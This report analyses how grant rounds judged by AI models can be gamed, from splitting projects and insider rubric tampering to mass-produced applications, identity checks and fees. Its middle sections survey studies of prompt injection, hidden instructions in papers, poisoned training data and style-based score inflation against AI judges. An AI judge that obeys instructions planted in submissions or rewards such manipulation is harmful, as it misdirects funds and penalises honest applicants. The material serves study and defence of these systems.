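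If a project's score equals its quality, splitting it gains nothing, because four parts of quality 25 score 100 in total, the same as the whole. Scoring by the square of quality also gives applicants no reason to split, but it rewards mergers. Two projects of quality 50 score 5,000 in total if they apply separately and 10,000 if they apply as one. Chen and colleagues' theorem about miners carries over if quality takes the place of computing power, so under the same conditions, only payment in proportion to quality removes the incentives both to split and to merge. This requires a judge that scores work 100 only if it is four times as good as work scored 25. It also assumes that the quality of the parts adds up to the quality of the whole.

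Most scoring scales don't start at zero, which is one reason applicants can gain points by submitting more applications. On a scale from 1 to 10, even a useless application gets 1 point. If a score is a fixed minimum plus points for quality, the applicant gets that minimum again with each extra application.

Flat payouts make splitting a project more profitable. In the extreme case, every application gets the same amount, so if one of ten applicants enters four times, their share rises from 10% to 4 out of 13, or 31%. More generally, a two-way split loses money only if the halves average less than half the score of the whole. AI judges rarely give scores that low. In the call where Thelwall and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.29 for Gemma's averaged scores, the mean was 4.70 out of 6. Half the mean would be about eight standard deviations below it. Gemma did not score any half-projects,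 so this only suggests how it would score them.

The impact half of the Regen Coordination round paid an average of $900 per project. If we again assume that payment was proportional to score and that the average score was 6, a project that scored 8 would have received $1,200. If its owner had been able to enter it as two projects that scored 5 each, the two would have received about $1,490 in total. There is no sign that anyone did this.

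Human judges can produce flat payouts too. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, reports that median voting in Optimism's programme gave the top 1% of projects only six times as much as the median project. A top project that could pass for seven median ones would have gained by splitting. Cervone saw the same incentive to split in Optimism's fifth round.

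Better voting rules don't necessarily help. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (2025) studies how platforms should divide subscription money among artists. It proves that an artist can gain by posing as several artists under independent markets, the moving-phantoms rule that protects minorities. Suppose two of three voters give everything to project A and the third gives everything to B. B gets a third of the pool. If B enters as two projects and its supporter splits the vote evenly between them, each gets a quarter, so B's owner gets half the pool.

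An application fee can stop the splitting, but honest applicants pay it too. In the square-root example with a pool of $10,000, the second application brings the owner another $358. The fee would have to be at least that much, even though an honest applicant receives only $1,000.

AI may make it easier to split a project into several applications. An applicant can use a model to turn one application into four in minutes. If an AI judge reads each application in a fresh session, as Regen Coordination's models did, it can't detect that the four share the same code. Comparing all the applications would help, although some large projects do consist of separate tools that could each deserve a grant.

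### From bribed voters to insiders

To buy the 17 votes that a project needed in Optimism's third round, an attacker would have had to approach several people, any of whom could have reported it. With an AI judge, bribing one person could be enough, because people still choose the model, write the rubric, set the weights and select the examples.

Suppose one project scores 9 for community benefit and 4 for technical quality, and another scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, they tie at 6.5. If an insider makes community benefit count three times as much as technical quality, the first project gets 7.75 and the second gets 5.75. The judge still gives each project the same score on each criterion, and neither applicant has lied. Unsuitable criteria had a similar effect by accident in the Mediterranean round.

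If the funder keeps the rubric secret, an insider could also leak it to a favoured applicant, who could then write to the exact criteria while everyone else guesses. Publishing the rubric removes this advantage.

A judge's instructions may include past applications with the scores they deserved, and these examples are a less obvious target. If an insider presents a friend's project as an example of a 10, the judge may give higher scores to work that resembles it. A funder that trains its judge on human verdicts has the same problem on a larger scale, because a bribed verdict on one project can affect the scores of projects the bribed person never saw. This too is an inference, since none of the funders described so far has reported such a case.

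The company that built the model also has influence. Thelwall and colleagues warn that commercial models may reflect their creators' political priorities, which could affect funding for research on sensitive topics such as gender identity. An applicant can't easily buy that influence, but a funder may find it hard to detect.

Insiders who alter an AI judge's rubric or examples face a new risk of being caught. If the funder saves every version of both, an auditor can score the same applications with the old and new versions and see who gained. An auditor can't rerun a badgeholder's vote to see how it would have gone without a bribe.

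### From campaigning to writing for the model

Applicants lobbied Optimism's badgeholders, but they have no reason to message a model, so they can put that effort into the application instead. This should help projects with few friends among the badgeholders. The advantage moves to people who know what the model scores highly. If the funder names its model and publishes its criteria, applicants can get much more precise feedback than they could by lobbying a badgeholder. They can have the same model score their drafts, and revise until the score stops rising.

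A study of job applications suggests that persuasive writing becomes a poor sign of effort and interest once everyone can produce it with AI. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* summarises the study, in which Cui, Dias and Ye at Yale examined five million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for freelance work. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, or 51%. But the correlation between tailoring a letter to the job and getting a callback fell by 51%, and employers turned to applicants' work history instead.

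The study looked at employers reading cover letters, but it is relevant to AI judges reading grant applications because the text became weaker evidence no matter who read it. A funder that reacts as the employers did will look at past work, which gives applicants a reason to fake a track record and puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

The flaws a model misses also affect how people write for it. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) planted 42 kinds of flaw, such as missing cost justifications and impossible timetables, in six real proposals to a British research council, then checked whether an AI reviewer criticised each flaw. It readily caught proposals that did not fit the call, but mostly missed flaws in clarity. Experienced human reviewers found most of its comments valid, but thought they focused too much on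 compliance and too little on the proposal as a whole.

An applicant who knew this could mention every requirement of the call and worry less about whether the argument makes sense. That would be the suit in Buterin's comparison, and it wouldn't require any false statements or hidden instructions. However, Thorne and colleagues used a fairly small model, GPT-OSS-20B, and had three other models decide whether it had found each flaw. A stronger reviewer may miss different flaws.

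The reviewer caught more flaws when it read the proposal section by section than when it read everything at once. A more expensive "council" of five AI personalities, including a cost analyst and a sceptic, did no better than a single reading.

Writing applications to suit the AI judge can help the funder. If the judge rewards applicants for explaining their costs, and they do, the funder learns more about those costs. Writing for the judge does harm when applicants can satisfy it without doing what the criterion was meant to encourage.

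### From airdrop farming to mass-produced applications

Cheap applications create much the same incentive as the tiny donations that airdrop farmers spread across Gitcoin's projects. Suppose a pool of $100,000 pays every application the same amount, and people keep applying as long as they expect to make money. They stop when another application would earn no more than it costs to write:

number of applications = pool ÷ cost of applying

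If a funder splits $100,000 evenly among all applications and each takes $500 worth of work, applicants break even at 200 applications. If a model can write one for $5, they break even at 20,000, when each application receives $5. These figures are illustrative, and real funders don't pay this evenly. A judge that gives weak applications nothing removes most of the incentive to mass-produce them, so mass production pays best when the judge can't tell weak applications from strong ones or when payouts are flat.

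Research funders are already receiving many more applications, though mostly from real researchers. The number of competitive applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, has nearly doubled since 2017, and the share that succeed has fallen from 36% to 19%, according to figures that Thorne and colleagues cite. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, 60% more than the year before. AI made applications easier to write, but the council had also extended eligibility from 2–7 years after a doctorate to 0–10 years (Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026)), so the total can't show how much of the rise came from AI.

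A flood of applications can hurt honest applicants even if none of the extra ones wins, because it uses up the reviewers' time. This differs from Gitcoin's rounds, where the farmers moved matching money. At 15 minutes each, 20,000 applications would take 5,000 hours to read. That gives the funder a strong reason to let a model do the first reading, which makes tailoring applications to the model more valuable.

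In 2026, CRANE, a UKRI-supported research network, used an AI "triage" tool that rejected half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person had read them (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). Academics objected to rejection by a machine, not to cheating, and CRANE then promised to reassess every application (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, 2026).

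Noise in a judge's scores gives people another reason to apply more than once. Thelwall and colleagues calculate that, when comparing two proposals, their best model would pick the one human reviewers preferred 57% to 61% of the time. So the proposal the reviewers thought weaker would win about 40% of the time. If its owner submitted two versions and the model's errors were independent, at least one would win about 64% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, since a model that gives an idea a low score in one version will probably do the same in the other.

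UKRI announced in October 2026 that it would interview applicants for riskier awards and work with research organisations to limit applications to some popular calls. Both measures make applying take more effort again, or at least more time. UKRI will also test AI assessment on past applications, comparing the model's assessments with the original decisions. Like the test at Stanford Impact Labs, this can't show what happens once applicants tailor their writing to a model.

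### Finding a weakness once

Someone who attacks a quadratic round with fake wallets has to pay for each wallet, and in a fixed pool each new wallet brings in less than the last. In the earlier example with a $600 pool, ten wallets brought project B's owner $257, and the next 90 brought only $278 more. If each wallet costs $5, those 90 cost $450, which is more than they bring in.

A weakness in an AI judge has a different cost. The attacker pays to find it, perhaps by trying hundreds of phrasings, and can then use it repeatedly. Suppose that finding it costs $500, each application costs $5, and the trick raises each payout by $100. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. After n applications, the attacker's profit is

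profit = (100 − 5)n − 500

An attacker loses $25 by submitting five applications but makes $70 by submitting six. Submitting a hundred would make $9,000 if the trick kept working and there was enough money to win.

The pool limits this attack as well. Six payouts of $100 would use up the $600 in the example, so the attacker needs a larger pool or several rounds. A shared judge is dangerous because it can give the attacker more pools to take from. If ten funders use the same model with similar instructions, a trick that works on one may work on all of them. The attacker could also sell the trick. Ten buyers paying $50 each would cover the cost of finding it, and each buyer would still make $45 on the first application.

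Reuse helps the defender too. Gitcoin had to find and squelch suspicious accounts one at a time, while a funder that discovers the trick can block every copy by changing the judge. Suppose the attacker uses the trick once per round, and the funder has a fixed chance of fixing the weakness after each use. With a 10% chance, the trick lasts ten rounds on average and earns $950 before the cost of finding it. With a 25% chance, it lasts four rounds and earns $380, which is less than it cost to find. The break-even point is 19%. A funder can therefore make the search unprofitable without catching every cheat, but the calculation fails if the attacker can use the trick many times before anyone notices.

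### The case for an AI judge

But an AI can read evidence that people don't have time to read. Owocki argues that funding public goods is fundamentally an information problem, too large for human attention. Deep Funding's map of how Ethereum projects depend on each other has more than 40,000 links, and a person who spent five minutes on each would need over 3,300 hours. A human judge with as little time as Optimism's badgeholders had in round 3 is also likely to reward the project with the best presentation.

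Reading more helps an AI judge only if the extra material is hard to fake. If it reads 200 pages from the applicant, it sees more of what the applicant chose to show. Code that the judge can run and records that other people keep are better evidence, because an applicant needs more than good writing to change them.

Unlike some of Optimism's badgeholders, an AI judge also has no personal ties to the applicants and no project of its own in the round, which removes vote trading and most private lobbying from the scoring. But using one gives more power to the people who run it, so the benefit depends on whether they are easier to watch than 145 voters. They may be, since there are fewer of them and they can publish what they do.

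The third argument is that a model applies one standard to everyone. Human reviewers agreed only weakly in Thelwall and colleagues' data, so an applicant's result can depend on who reads the proposal. A model's scores also vary between runs, but a funder can easily average them. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that appears in every run, and a cheat who exploits that bias will succeed more reliably than one who has to guess which person will review the proposal.

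A funder can also test a model in ways that would be impractical with people. It can remove a suspicious paragraph, score the application again and see how much the score changes. It can also add false claims to old applications and count how many the model treats as true. Human reviewers would remember the first version, and few would agree to read the same application dozens of times.

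## How easily are AI judges misled in tests?

Researchers have tested how easily AI judges are misled, mostly with judges of chatbot answers and scientific papers, and with no grant money at stake. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for an April 2026 survey of the field and selected 45, eight of which describe attacks on the judge itself. Some attackers corrupt the judge before it reads any submissions, by tampering with its training data or its rubric. In a grant round, that would usually take an insider. Other attackers put the attack in the submitted text, which any applicant can do.

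The insider attacks in the survey were effective and hard to notice. Tong and colleagues roughly tripled an attacker's score by tampering with 1% of a judge's training examples. Ding and colleagues edited only the rubric. The judge's accuracy fell by up to 27.9% on the questions they targeted, but its results stayed good on the benchmark meant to check it. Independent evaluators rated the biased rubrics higher than the originals. A funder who approves a new rubric by reading it or testing it on a standard benchmark could easily miss such a change.

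### Planted instructions

The survey lists one study of prompt injection, with peak success rates of 73.8% and 67.7% on two small open models, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports tests of five judges, each on 200 prompts from four tasks, such as comparing chatbot answers and reviewing code. An attack counted as a success if the judge changed its score by at least two points or changed its preference between two answers. Taken literally, this definition includes changes that hurt the attacker.

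The 67.7% success rate comes from a weaker type of attack. The strongest type succeeded 72.3% of the time against the larger Gemma model, 45.7% against GPT-4 and 42.9% against Claude 3 Opus, the latter two of which were leading models in 2023 and early 2024. Each figure has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points.

An ordinary applicant would probably succeed less often, because the strongest attack could query the judge up to 1,000 times. Al Masoud and colleagues also report that attacks through the judge's instructions beat attacks through the submitted text by 15 points on average, but applicants normally can't change those instructions.

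Scientific peer review is a closer parallel to grant review, because in both the author of a long document wants a good verdict from a reader with too little time. In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) hid text in papers and measured how many more of them each AI reviewer then accepted. They tried 15 types of attack on 13 models, using 200 papers for the open models and 50 for the closed ones. Some of the papers were blank conference templates.

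In the worst case, the share of papers that Mistral Small accepted rose by 86 percentage points. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, it did not rise under any of the attacks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose by up to 13 points, which looks like six papers out of 46. Samples this small can't rule out attacks that occasionally work. An attack that fails on all of 50 papers could still have a true success rate as high as 6%.

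Counting acceptances also misses smaller gains that matter to a funder who pays by score. One attack raised GPT-5 Mini's average score by 1.84 points out of 35 without getting any more papers accepted. A fund that divides money in proportion to scores would give those papers more money. Other attacks backfired. Several models, including GPT-5, gave lower scores when told that other people admired the paper.

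Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, used a larger sample of 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences, and 12 models. They hid a single instruction in each paper, invisible to a human reader. They then took the papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, and counted how many now reached 8. The ranges in this table cover the three conferences:

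| Model | Version from | Papers below 8 before the attack | Share of those that rose to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | July 2024 | 28–70% | 26–94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 53–100% | 0–8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 13–44% | 63–69% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | March 2026 | 6–29% | 25–68% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 88–97% | 0–5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | March 2026 | 99–100% | 0% |
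| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 14–48% | 63–71% |

The newest model in the table is one of the easiest to mislead, so newer models aren't necessarily more resistant. The developer seems to matter more than the release date. But the table somewhat exaggerates the differences between models, because each model had its own set of low-scoring papers. The Gemini models initially gave most papers at least an 8. Two of the conferences used a scale without a 7, so a paper with a 6 needed to rise only one step to reach an 8.

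Averages can also hide large effects. *Beyond Imitation*, an October 2026 benchmark of AI review systems, reports that adding text to papers changed one system's scores very little on average, but that the effect varied widely between papers. It also reports, based on a reading of the reviews, that the text had strongly influenced every system. A funder who checks only for a change in the average score could miss a few large payouts.

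Strong models from late 2026 resist a simple planted instruction much better. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) gave judges pairs of answers and inserted a note addressed to the evaluator in the worse answer. The note reversed 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's correct verdicts. For GPT-5.6, it reversed 1.1% when the model reasoned before answering and 2.3% when it did not. For Qwen3.5 4B, a small open model, it reversed 77.3%.

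Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities without writing any text and are much cheaper to run. The note reversed none of the correct verdicts from DReX-Max, the most robust model, but it reversed 49% of those from Mercury-Decide. Both models were among the most accurate of the 14 on ordinary questions. A funder who chooses a cheap judge for its accuracy could therefore get one that is very easy to mislead, so the funder has to test for this weakness separately.

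### Hidden instructions in real papers

Authors were already trying this outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues cite 2025 reports in *Nature* and *The Guardian* about preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The authors had reason to expect that AI might review their papers. Sahoo and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote up to 21% of the reviews at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

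ICLR's 2026 rules classify hidden instructions to a model as research misconduct. ICML, another large conference, now has two sets of rules for reviewers, one of which lets them use language models that protect the confidentiality of submissions. Some defenders also hide text markers in manuscripts to expose reviewers who hand the whole job to a model, using tools described in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026).

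Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that the instructions have since appeared in published work. In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted one such paper for breaching its editorial policies (Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026)). Editors and reviewers had either missed the text or let it through. These cases show that authors try to influence AI reviewers, but not how often it works, because nobody knows what reviews the papers would have received without the instructions.

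### Better scores for the same work

A rule against hidden text doesn't stop authors from raising their AI review scores by changing only the style. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording a paper's abstract, with the science unchanged, raised scores by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the first AI review had recommended rejection.

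GPT-5.4 Mini resisted a planted instruction in Li and colleagues' test, never raising a paper's score to 8. In the other test, it still gave higher scores when a paper had a new abstract. The tests use different measures, a threshold and an average, but together they suggest that training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't stop it from rewarding style.

At the rough estimate of $150 a point for the Regen Coordination round, even a gain of 1.31 points would have brought in nearly $200, provided the human reviewers had left the scores alone. Gal says the rewording costs about $1 and is hard to tell apart from ordinary editing. A funder could hardly ban it without also banning applicants from improving their drafts.

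*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in style alone raised the scores given by five AI judges from 2024 and 2025 by one to two points on a nine-point scale. A standard correction for features such as length barely reduced the inflated scores. However, the gains often failed to carry over from one judge to another.

Subramanian found similar weaknesses in late-2026 models. Adding a fake citation to the worse of two answers changed about 30% of the verdicts of every judge that writes text, including Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. The planted note almost never swayed that same model. The two tests used different questions, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Fake citations are a risk in grant applications, where applicants can cite a user study or a partner organisation to support a claim the judge can't check.

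Tone had an even larger effect. When Subramanian replaced the better answer with an angry, fearful or sad version, between 58% and 91% of those judges' verdicts changed. Two models compared the rewrites with the originals, and the results were similar without the rewrites that had changed the substance. An applicant can't rewrite a rival's proposal, so this test is a poor guide to cheating. The greater worry is that judges could mark down honest applicants for their tone, such as a community group that writes angrily about a polluted river.

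Making the worse answer longer changed at most 6% of verdicts in direct comparisons. But on a benchmark designed to separate style from correctness, the judges lost 9 to 19 percentage points of accuracy when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. In Li and colleagues' study, AI reviewers devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than human reviewers did, with a gap of 14 to 20 points for several models. Thorne and colleagues found the same weakness in an AI reviewer of grant proposals.

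### Filters, comparisons and committees

Neither Sahoo and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested a defence. Maloyan did, using the strongest attack on Gemma 3 4B:

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Content moderation | 67.5% |
| Filter for instructions | 63.7% |
| Check for unusual text | 58.4% |
| All three filters together | 42.1% |
| Committee of three models | 39.4% |
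| Committee of five models | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven models | 19.3% |

The check for unusual text measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts the words, so strange strings of words score higher than fluent prose. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such a check scored between 0.70 and 0.82 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Three detectors missed between 40% and 100% of cases of a different attack, which its designers had optimised to read naturally.

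A filter with an F1 of 0.8 in a test could still wrongly flag many honest entrants in a real round. If half the texts in the test are attacks, a filter scores 0.8 when it catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the honest texts. If seven of a contest's 685 entries contained hidden instructions, the rate that researchers found in résumés, the same filter would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about 136 honest entrants, so most of the work would be clearing honest people.

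None of these filters is designed to flag good writing, and a polished application with an invented citation may even have lower perplexity than an honest one.

Committees did better than filters in Maloyan's test. The committee decides by majority vote, so an attack has to mislead at least four of seven judges. If an attack misled each judge independently 45.7% of the time, the rate for GPT-4, it would win a majority about 41% of the time. The measured success rate was only 19.3%, which corresponds to about 35% per judge. Maloyan's likely explanation is that an attack fitted to one model works less well on models with a different design. In preliminary tests, committees from a single model family gave much less protection because their members made the same mistakes.

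Seven judges cost about seven times as much to run as one of similar size. They also protect less against an attacker who can test attacks on all seven, because an attack no longer has to carry over from one model to the rest. Score gains from writing style that don't carry over between models should also shrink in a mixed committee, but Maloyan tested only prompt injection.

A committee can also send an application to a person instead of deciding by vote, as Maloyan's design does when too few of the models agree. That would help against a planted instruction that works on two of seven judges, but not against a fake citation that misleads all seven. Maloyan does not report how many attacks this step would catch on its own.

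The way a funder asks for a verdict also affects how easily a judge is misled. In one experiment in the survey, judges that scored each text separately were easier to mislead than judges that compared two texts. A tournament like the one at Stanford Impact Labs may therefore be somewhat safer than scoring from 1 to 10. In another study, changing the prompt template, the standard wording around the submission, could change a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. That is a larger difference than the three filters made together, and a new template costs almost nothing to run.

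Subramanian split the verdict into separate questions, much as SAGE does with its 228 checks. This reduced the effect of the planted note on all but one of the decision models vulnerable to it. But it made DReX-Max, the most robust of them, more vulnerable to another type of injection, whose success rate rose from 5.1% to 21.7%. Giving the judge a correct answer to compare against removed nearly all the preference for elaborate answers in the two decision models for which Subramanian reports this result. Grant applications have no correct answer, though independent facts such as download counts could partly take its place.

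In a pilot at AAAI, another AI conference, a second model checked the AI reviews without seeing the papers (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). An instruction hidden in a paper can't reach the second model directly, but that model also can't check whether the paper deserves the praise in the review.

### Attackers who try again

Most of these tests use a fixed attack and count how often it works, but real applicants can see what fails and revise their attacks. In Maloyan's experiments, a simple fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4 in 32.4% of attempts, and an adaptive one in 45.7%. Subramanian used a fixed note, so the 0.4% success rate against Claude Opus 5.5 applies only to that note and may be well below what a persistent attacker could achieve. None of the studies described here ran an adaptive attack on a leading model from late 2026.

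Even a low success rate can help an applicant who tries many times. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of misleading the judge, someone who tried 35 versions of an application would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can rehearse on the same model can test those versions privately, with no risk of being caught.

Commercial systems with built-in defences have also been misled. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a test of PAI-Judge, a judging service from Alibaba. Conventional attacks failed, but combining two methods raised average scores from about 1.5 to more than 6. A funder who had tried only the conventional attacks would have concluded that the service was safe.

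Appeals give applicants another way to mislead an AI judge. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports that AI judges gave stable verdicts when asked the same question again, but often reversed them when someone challenged the result in conversation, especially someone who claimed authority. A funder who tests a judge by running it ten times on each application would find it reliable, but if rejected applicants can then argue with the same model, the most insistent may get their verdicts changed.

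The tests also leave out what an attacker stands to win or lose. A researcher loses nothing if an attack fails, while an applicant may lose a grant and a reputation. That should deter people who have an honest chance of winning, but it deters anonymous applicants much less because they can easily create a new wallet and project name. Larger prizes would also justify more effort than these experiments allowed. Some people continue even after being exposed. In August 2026, Techdirt reported on a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid instructions to AI systems in court filings, then hid more after being caught.

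## Do identity checks, secrecy and payout caps still protect the money?

Gitcoin's first identity checks relied on accounts that donors already had elsewhere. In round 14, donors could connect accounts from GitHub, Google and services such as BrightID, which tries to establish that each user is a different person. According to Gitcoin, these connections raised a donation's weight in the matching from 50% of normal to as much as 150%.

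### Credentials and wallet histories

Passport launched during that round and combined such credentials, called stamps, into a single score. Owocki (2026), in *Sybil Resistance & Identity*, calls this a "weight of evidence" approach, in which several weak signals add up to a strong one. To choose the weights, Gitcoin's fraud team tried 37 billion combinations on two computers over six days. It picked the combination that best separated the accounts its reviewers had labelled sybils from the rest, so the reviewers' mistakes also affected the weights.

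The signals were weak partly because attackers could get them too. *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* suggests that accounts meeting only the basic requirements are cheap and easy to get. Stamps based on a person's history with Gitcoin took more effort to earn, and the analysis recommended giving them more weight.

By GG19, in late 2023, a donor needed a score of at least 15 to attract matching, and higher scores attracted more matching. Gitcoin's *GG19 Program Round Results* reports that 76% of about 44,600 users reached the threshold. But Gitcoin's *GG19 OSS Round Review* acknowledges that communities new to the platform found it hard to reach.

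For GG20, Gitcoin replaced the stamps with its model of wallet histories, which gives each wallet a score from 0 to 100 without the donor having to do anything. To compare the two methods, Joel_m and umarkhaneth recalculated GG19's payouts with and without each one and measured how much matching moved between projects. The stamps had kept nearly a quarter of users from attracting any matching, but they moved only 9,643 DAI, or about 1.6% of the round's $600,000 pool. The model moved 82,356 DAI, or about 14%.

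Moving more money helps only if it goes to the right projects. To check whether it did, a member of Gitcoin's team rated every project's legitimacy from 1 to 5, which Joel_m and umarkhaneth call a "hand-wavey approximation". Projects rated 1 or 2 lost slightly more under the model than under the stamps, and projects with higher ratings gained. That is some evidence for the model, but it depends on one insider's impressions.

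Joel_m and umarkhaneth also warn that the model may have looked better because people had spent many rounds learning to game stamps, while no attacker had yet had a chance to game the model. An attacker can prepare for the model by giving each wallet a history. *Beta rounds vote analysis*, an earlier study of Gitcoin's donors, found that a cut-off of 20 transactions excluded 99% of the known sybil addresses, and a cut-off of five or six excluded 90%. Many known genuine donors failed too, so the study recommended treating a long history as evidence of a real person but not treating a short one as evidence of a fake. Transactions are also cheap on newer networks. In June 2025, a million transactions on Optimism's networks cost roughly 2 ETH, so 20 transactions for each of 1,000 wallets would cost about 0.04 ETH. A model can look at more than the number of transactions, but attackers can learn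 to imitate other patterns too.

After GG23's results came out in 2025, a forum user alleged that this had already happened. The user claimed to have traced large sums from projects' own wallets, through intermediate transfers, to wallets that had passed Passport and then donated more than 99% of the money back. Gitcoin replied that it was investigating (Gitcoin, *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results*, 2025), and the claim remains unverified. If it is true, the wallets could have been fakes with convincing histories, or they could have belonged to real people in on the deal, whom an identity check isn't meant to catch.

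The model also shut out newcomers. In round 14, the head of Gitcoin's fraud team had argued that strict checks silence real people who lack the time or means to complete them. The model's check takes users no time, but people new to Ethereum can't pass it by making an effort. Before GG20, a project owner who was bringing in a community of newcomers complained about this, and Gitcoin answered that it would first serve people already active in crypto. In GG23, donations from wallets without a history reached the projects but would probably still attract no matching funds (Gitcoin's *GG23 Sybil Resistance Strategy*).

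In spring 2026, an Ethereum security round required either a model score of at least 50 or a stamp score of at least 15. Holonym Foundation (2026), which now runs Passport, says the model returns minus one when it has too little data, and the user can then collect stamps instead. One stamp comes from reading the chip in a biometric passport, which should be much harder to buy in bulk than a GitHub account.

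### What an identity check could do for an AI judge

An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a unique person, but it doesn't assess the quality of their work. A verified person can still submit a useless project, invent a citation or hide an instruction to the AI judge. The job seekers who planted instructions in their résumés were presumably real people. The check also can't show whether a person or a model wrote the application.

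Identity checks can still make it harder to apply repeatedly under different names. Immunefi, a platform that pays people for reporting security flaws in crypto projects, began using them this way in May 2026. Anyone submitting a report must either pass Passport's identity check for free or pay a one-time fee. Holonym Foundation says this protects the time of Immunefi's reviewers. But each person has to pass the check only once, so it doesn't on its own stop a verified person from sending many bad reports.

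Identity checks can give bans more force. Bugcrowd, a platform for security reports, permanently bans accounts that farm submissions and considers reinstating them only after an appeal and an identity check. Without such checks, somebody who loses one account can open another. A funder could likewise require a verified identity before the first application and exclude from later rounds anyone it catches cheating.

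The newcomer problem should be smaller for applicants than for donors. Someone giving $5 may not bother if they have to scan a passport first, while someone seeking a $2,000 grant has a reason to finish the check. A check based on wallet history would be a poor choice, though, because a good environmental or research project may never have used a blockchain.

Funders could also use Passport to check applicants' evidence. If a project claims 2,000 users on a blockchain, the funder can count only the wallets that pass and give the judge that number instead of the applicant's. This applies the old defence against fake donors to fake users, and it has the same weaknesses.

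### Fees, deposits and quotas

Programmes that accept security reports have already faced the flood of easily produced submissions that grant funders fear. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports about flaws in its open-source products after invalid AI-generated ones overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic (2026), *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Apple had capped submissions two months earlier (Washenko (2026), *Apple caps bug bounty program due to deluge of AI submissions*). ZCG, which funds projects around the cryptocurrency Zcash, closed its own programme for security reports, noting that reviewers must take even invented flaws seriously until they have checked them.

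A fee makes each extra application cost something again. In the earlier example of a $100,000 pool split evenly, a $95 fee on top of the $5 writing cost would lower the break-even point from 20,000 applications to 1,000. Lowering it to 200 would take a $495 fee, which people who still write their own applications would pay on top of doing $500 worth of work.

The Ethereum Foundation charges a small fee for each security report and destroys the money, so it has no financial reason to attract bad reports. It also requires a demonstration that reviewers can reproduce, usually on a small test network, and discards reports without one. The Foundation still warns on its submission form that replies may take several days because reports have increased so much. The demonstration is probably better evidence of quality than the fee, because a reviewer can run it and see whether the flaw exists. Few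 grant applicants could prove the value of their work so directly, but a funder can require those who claim to have written working code to submit it.

Fees also deter honest people with little money. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) argues that a fee stops authors from treating submission as a free lottery and encourages them to improve their papers first, but concedes that it could shut out poorly funded researchers.

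One AI conference found a way to spare most of them. IJCAI-ECAI 2026's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) charges $100 per paper but waives the fee if none of the paper's authors appears on another submission. The proceeds support the reviewers. A grant round could copy this to discourage owners from splitting a project into several applications. In the earlier example with square-root scoring, ten equal projects shared a pool of $10,000. If one owner splits a project, the extra income before and after fees is:

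| Applications | Extra income | After $100 per application | After $205 per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 (waived) | $0 (waived) |
| 2 | $358 | $158 | −$52 |
| 3 | $614 | $314 | −$1 |
| 4 | $818 | $418 | −$2 |
| 10 | $1,600 | $600 | −$450 |

A $100 fee is too low here, but a $205 fee makes every split unprofitable and costs an honest applicant with one project nothing. The fee only works if the funder knows which applications are parts of the same project. A team of four can submit each part under a different member's name and claim four waivers, even if all four pass an identity check.

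In 2021, the crypto hackathon organiser DoraHacks considered requiring each donor to lock up a refundable deposit of 1 ETH until the round ended, so that someone using ten wallets would need 10 ETH. Its post, *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants*, points out that this would exclude anyone who doesn't have 1 ETH, while an attacker could borrow the money. At 5% annual interest, a well-connected attacker would pay about 0.04 ETH to borrow 10 ETH for a month.

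A critic in Gitcoin's round 14 debate proposed that everyone stake $25 in Gitcoin's token behind their Passport to get the full matching bonus. Anyone who couldn't afford the stake could ask to be lent the money. If analysis later suggested that an account was a sybil, others could challenge its stake. An attacker would then risk losing $25 per account instead of just paying interest.

A funder could likewise require a deposit with each application and keep it if the application turns out to be spam. If the funder catches 90% of spam and mistakes 5% of honest applications for spam, a $100 deposit costs a spammer $90 on average and an honest applicant $5. But if an AI judge decides what counts as spam, anyone who can mislead the judge also gets the deposit back.

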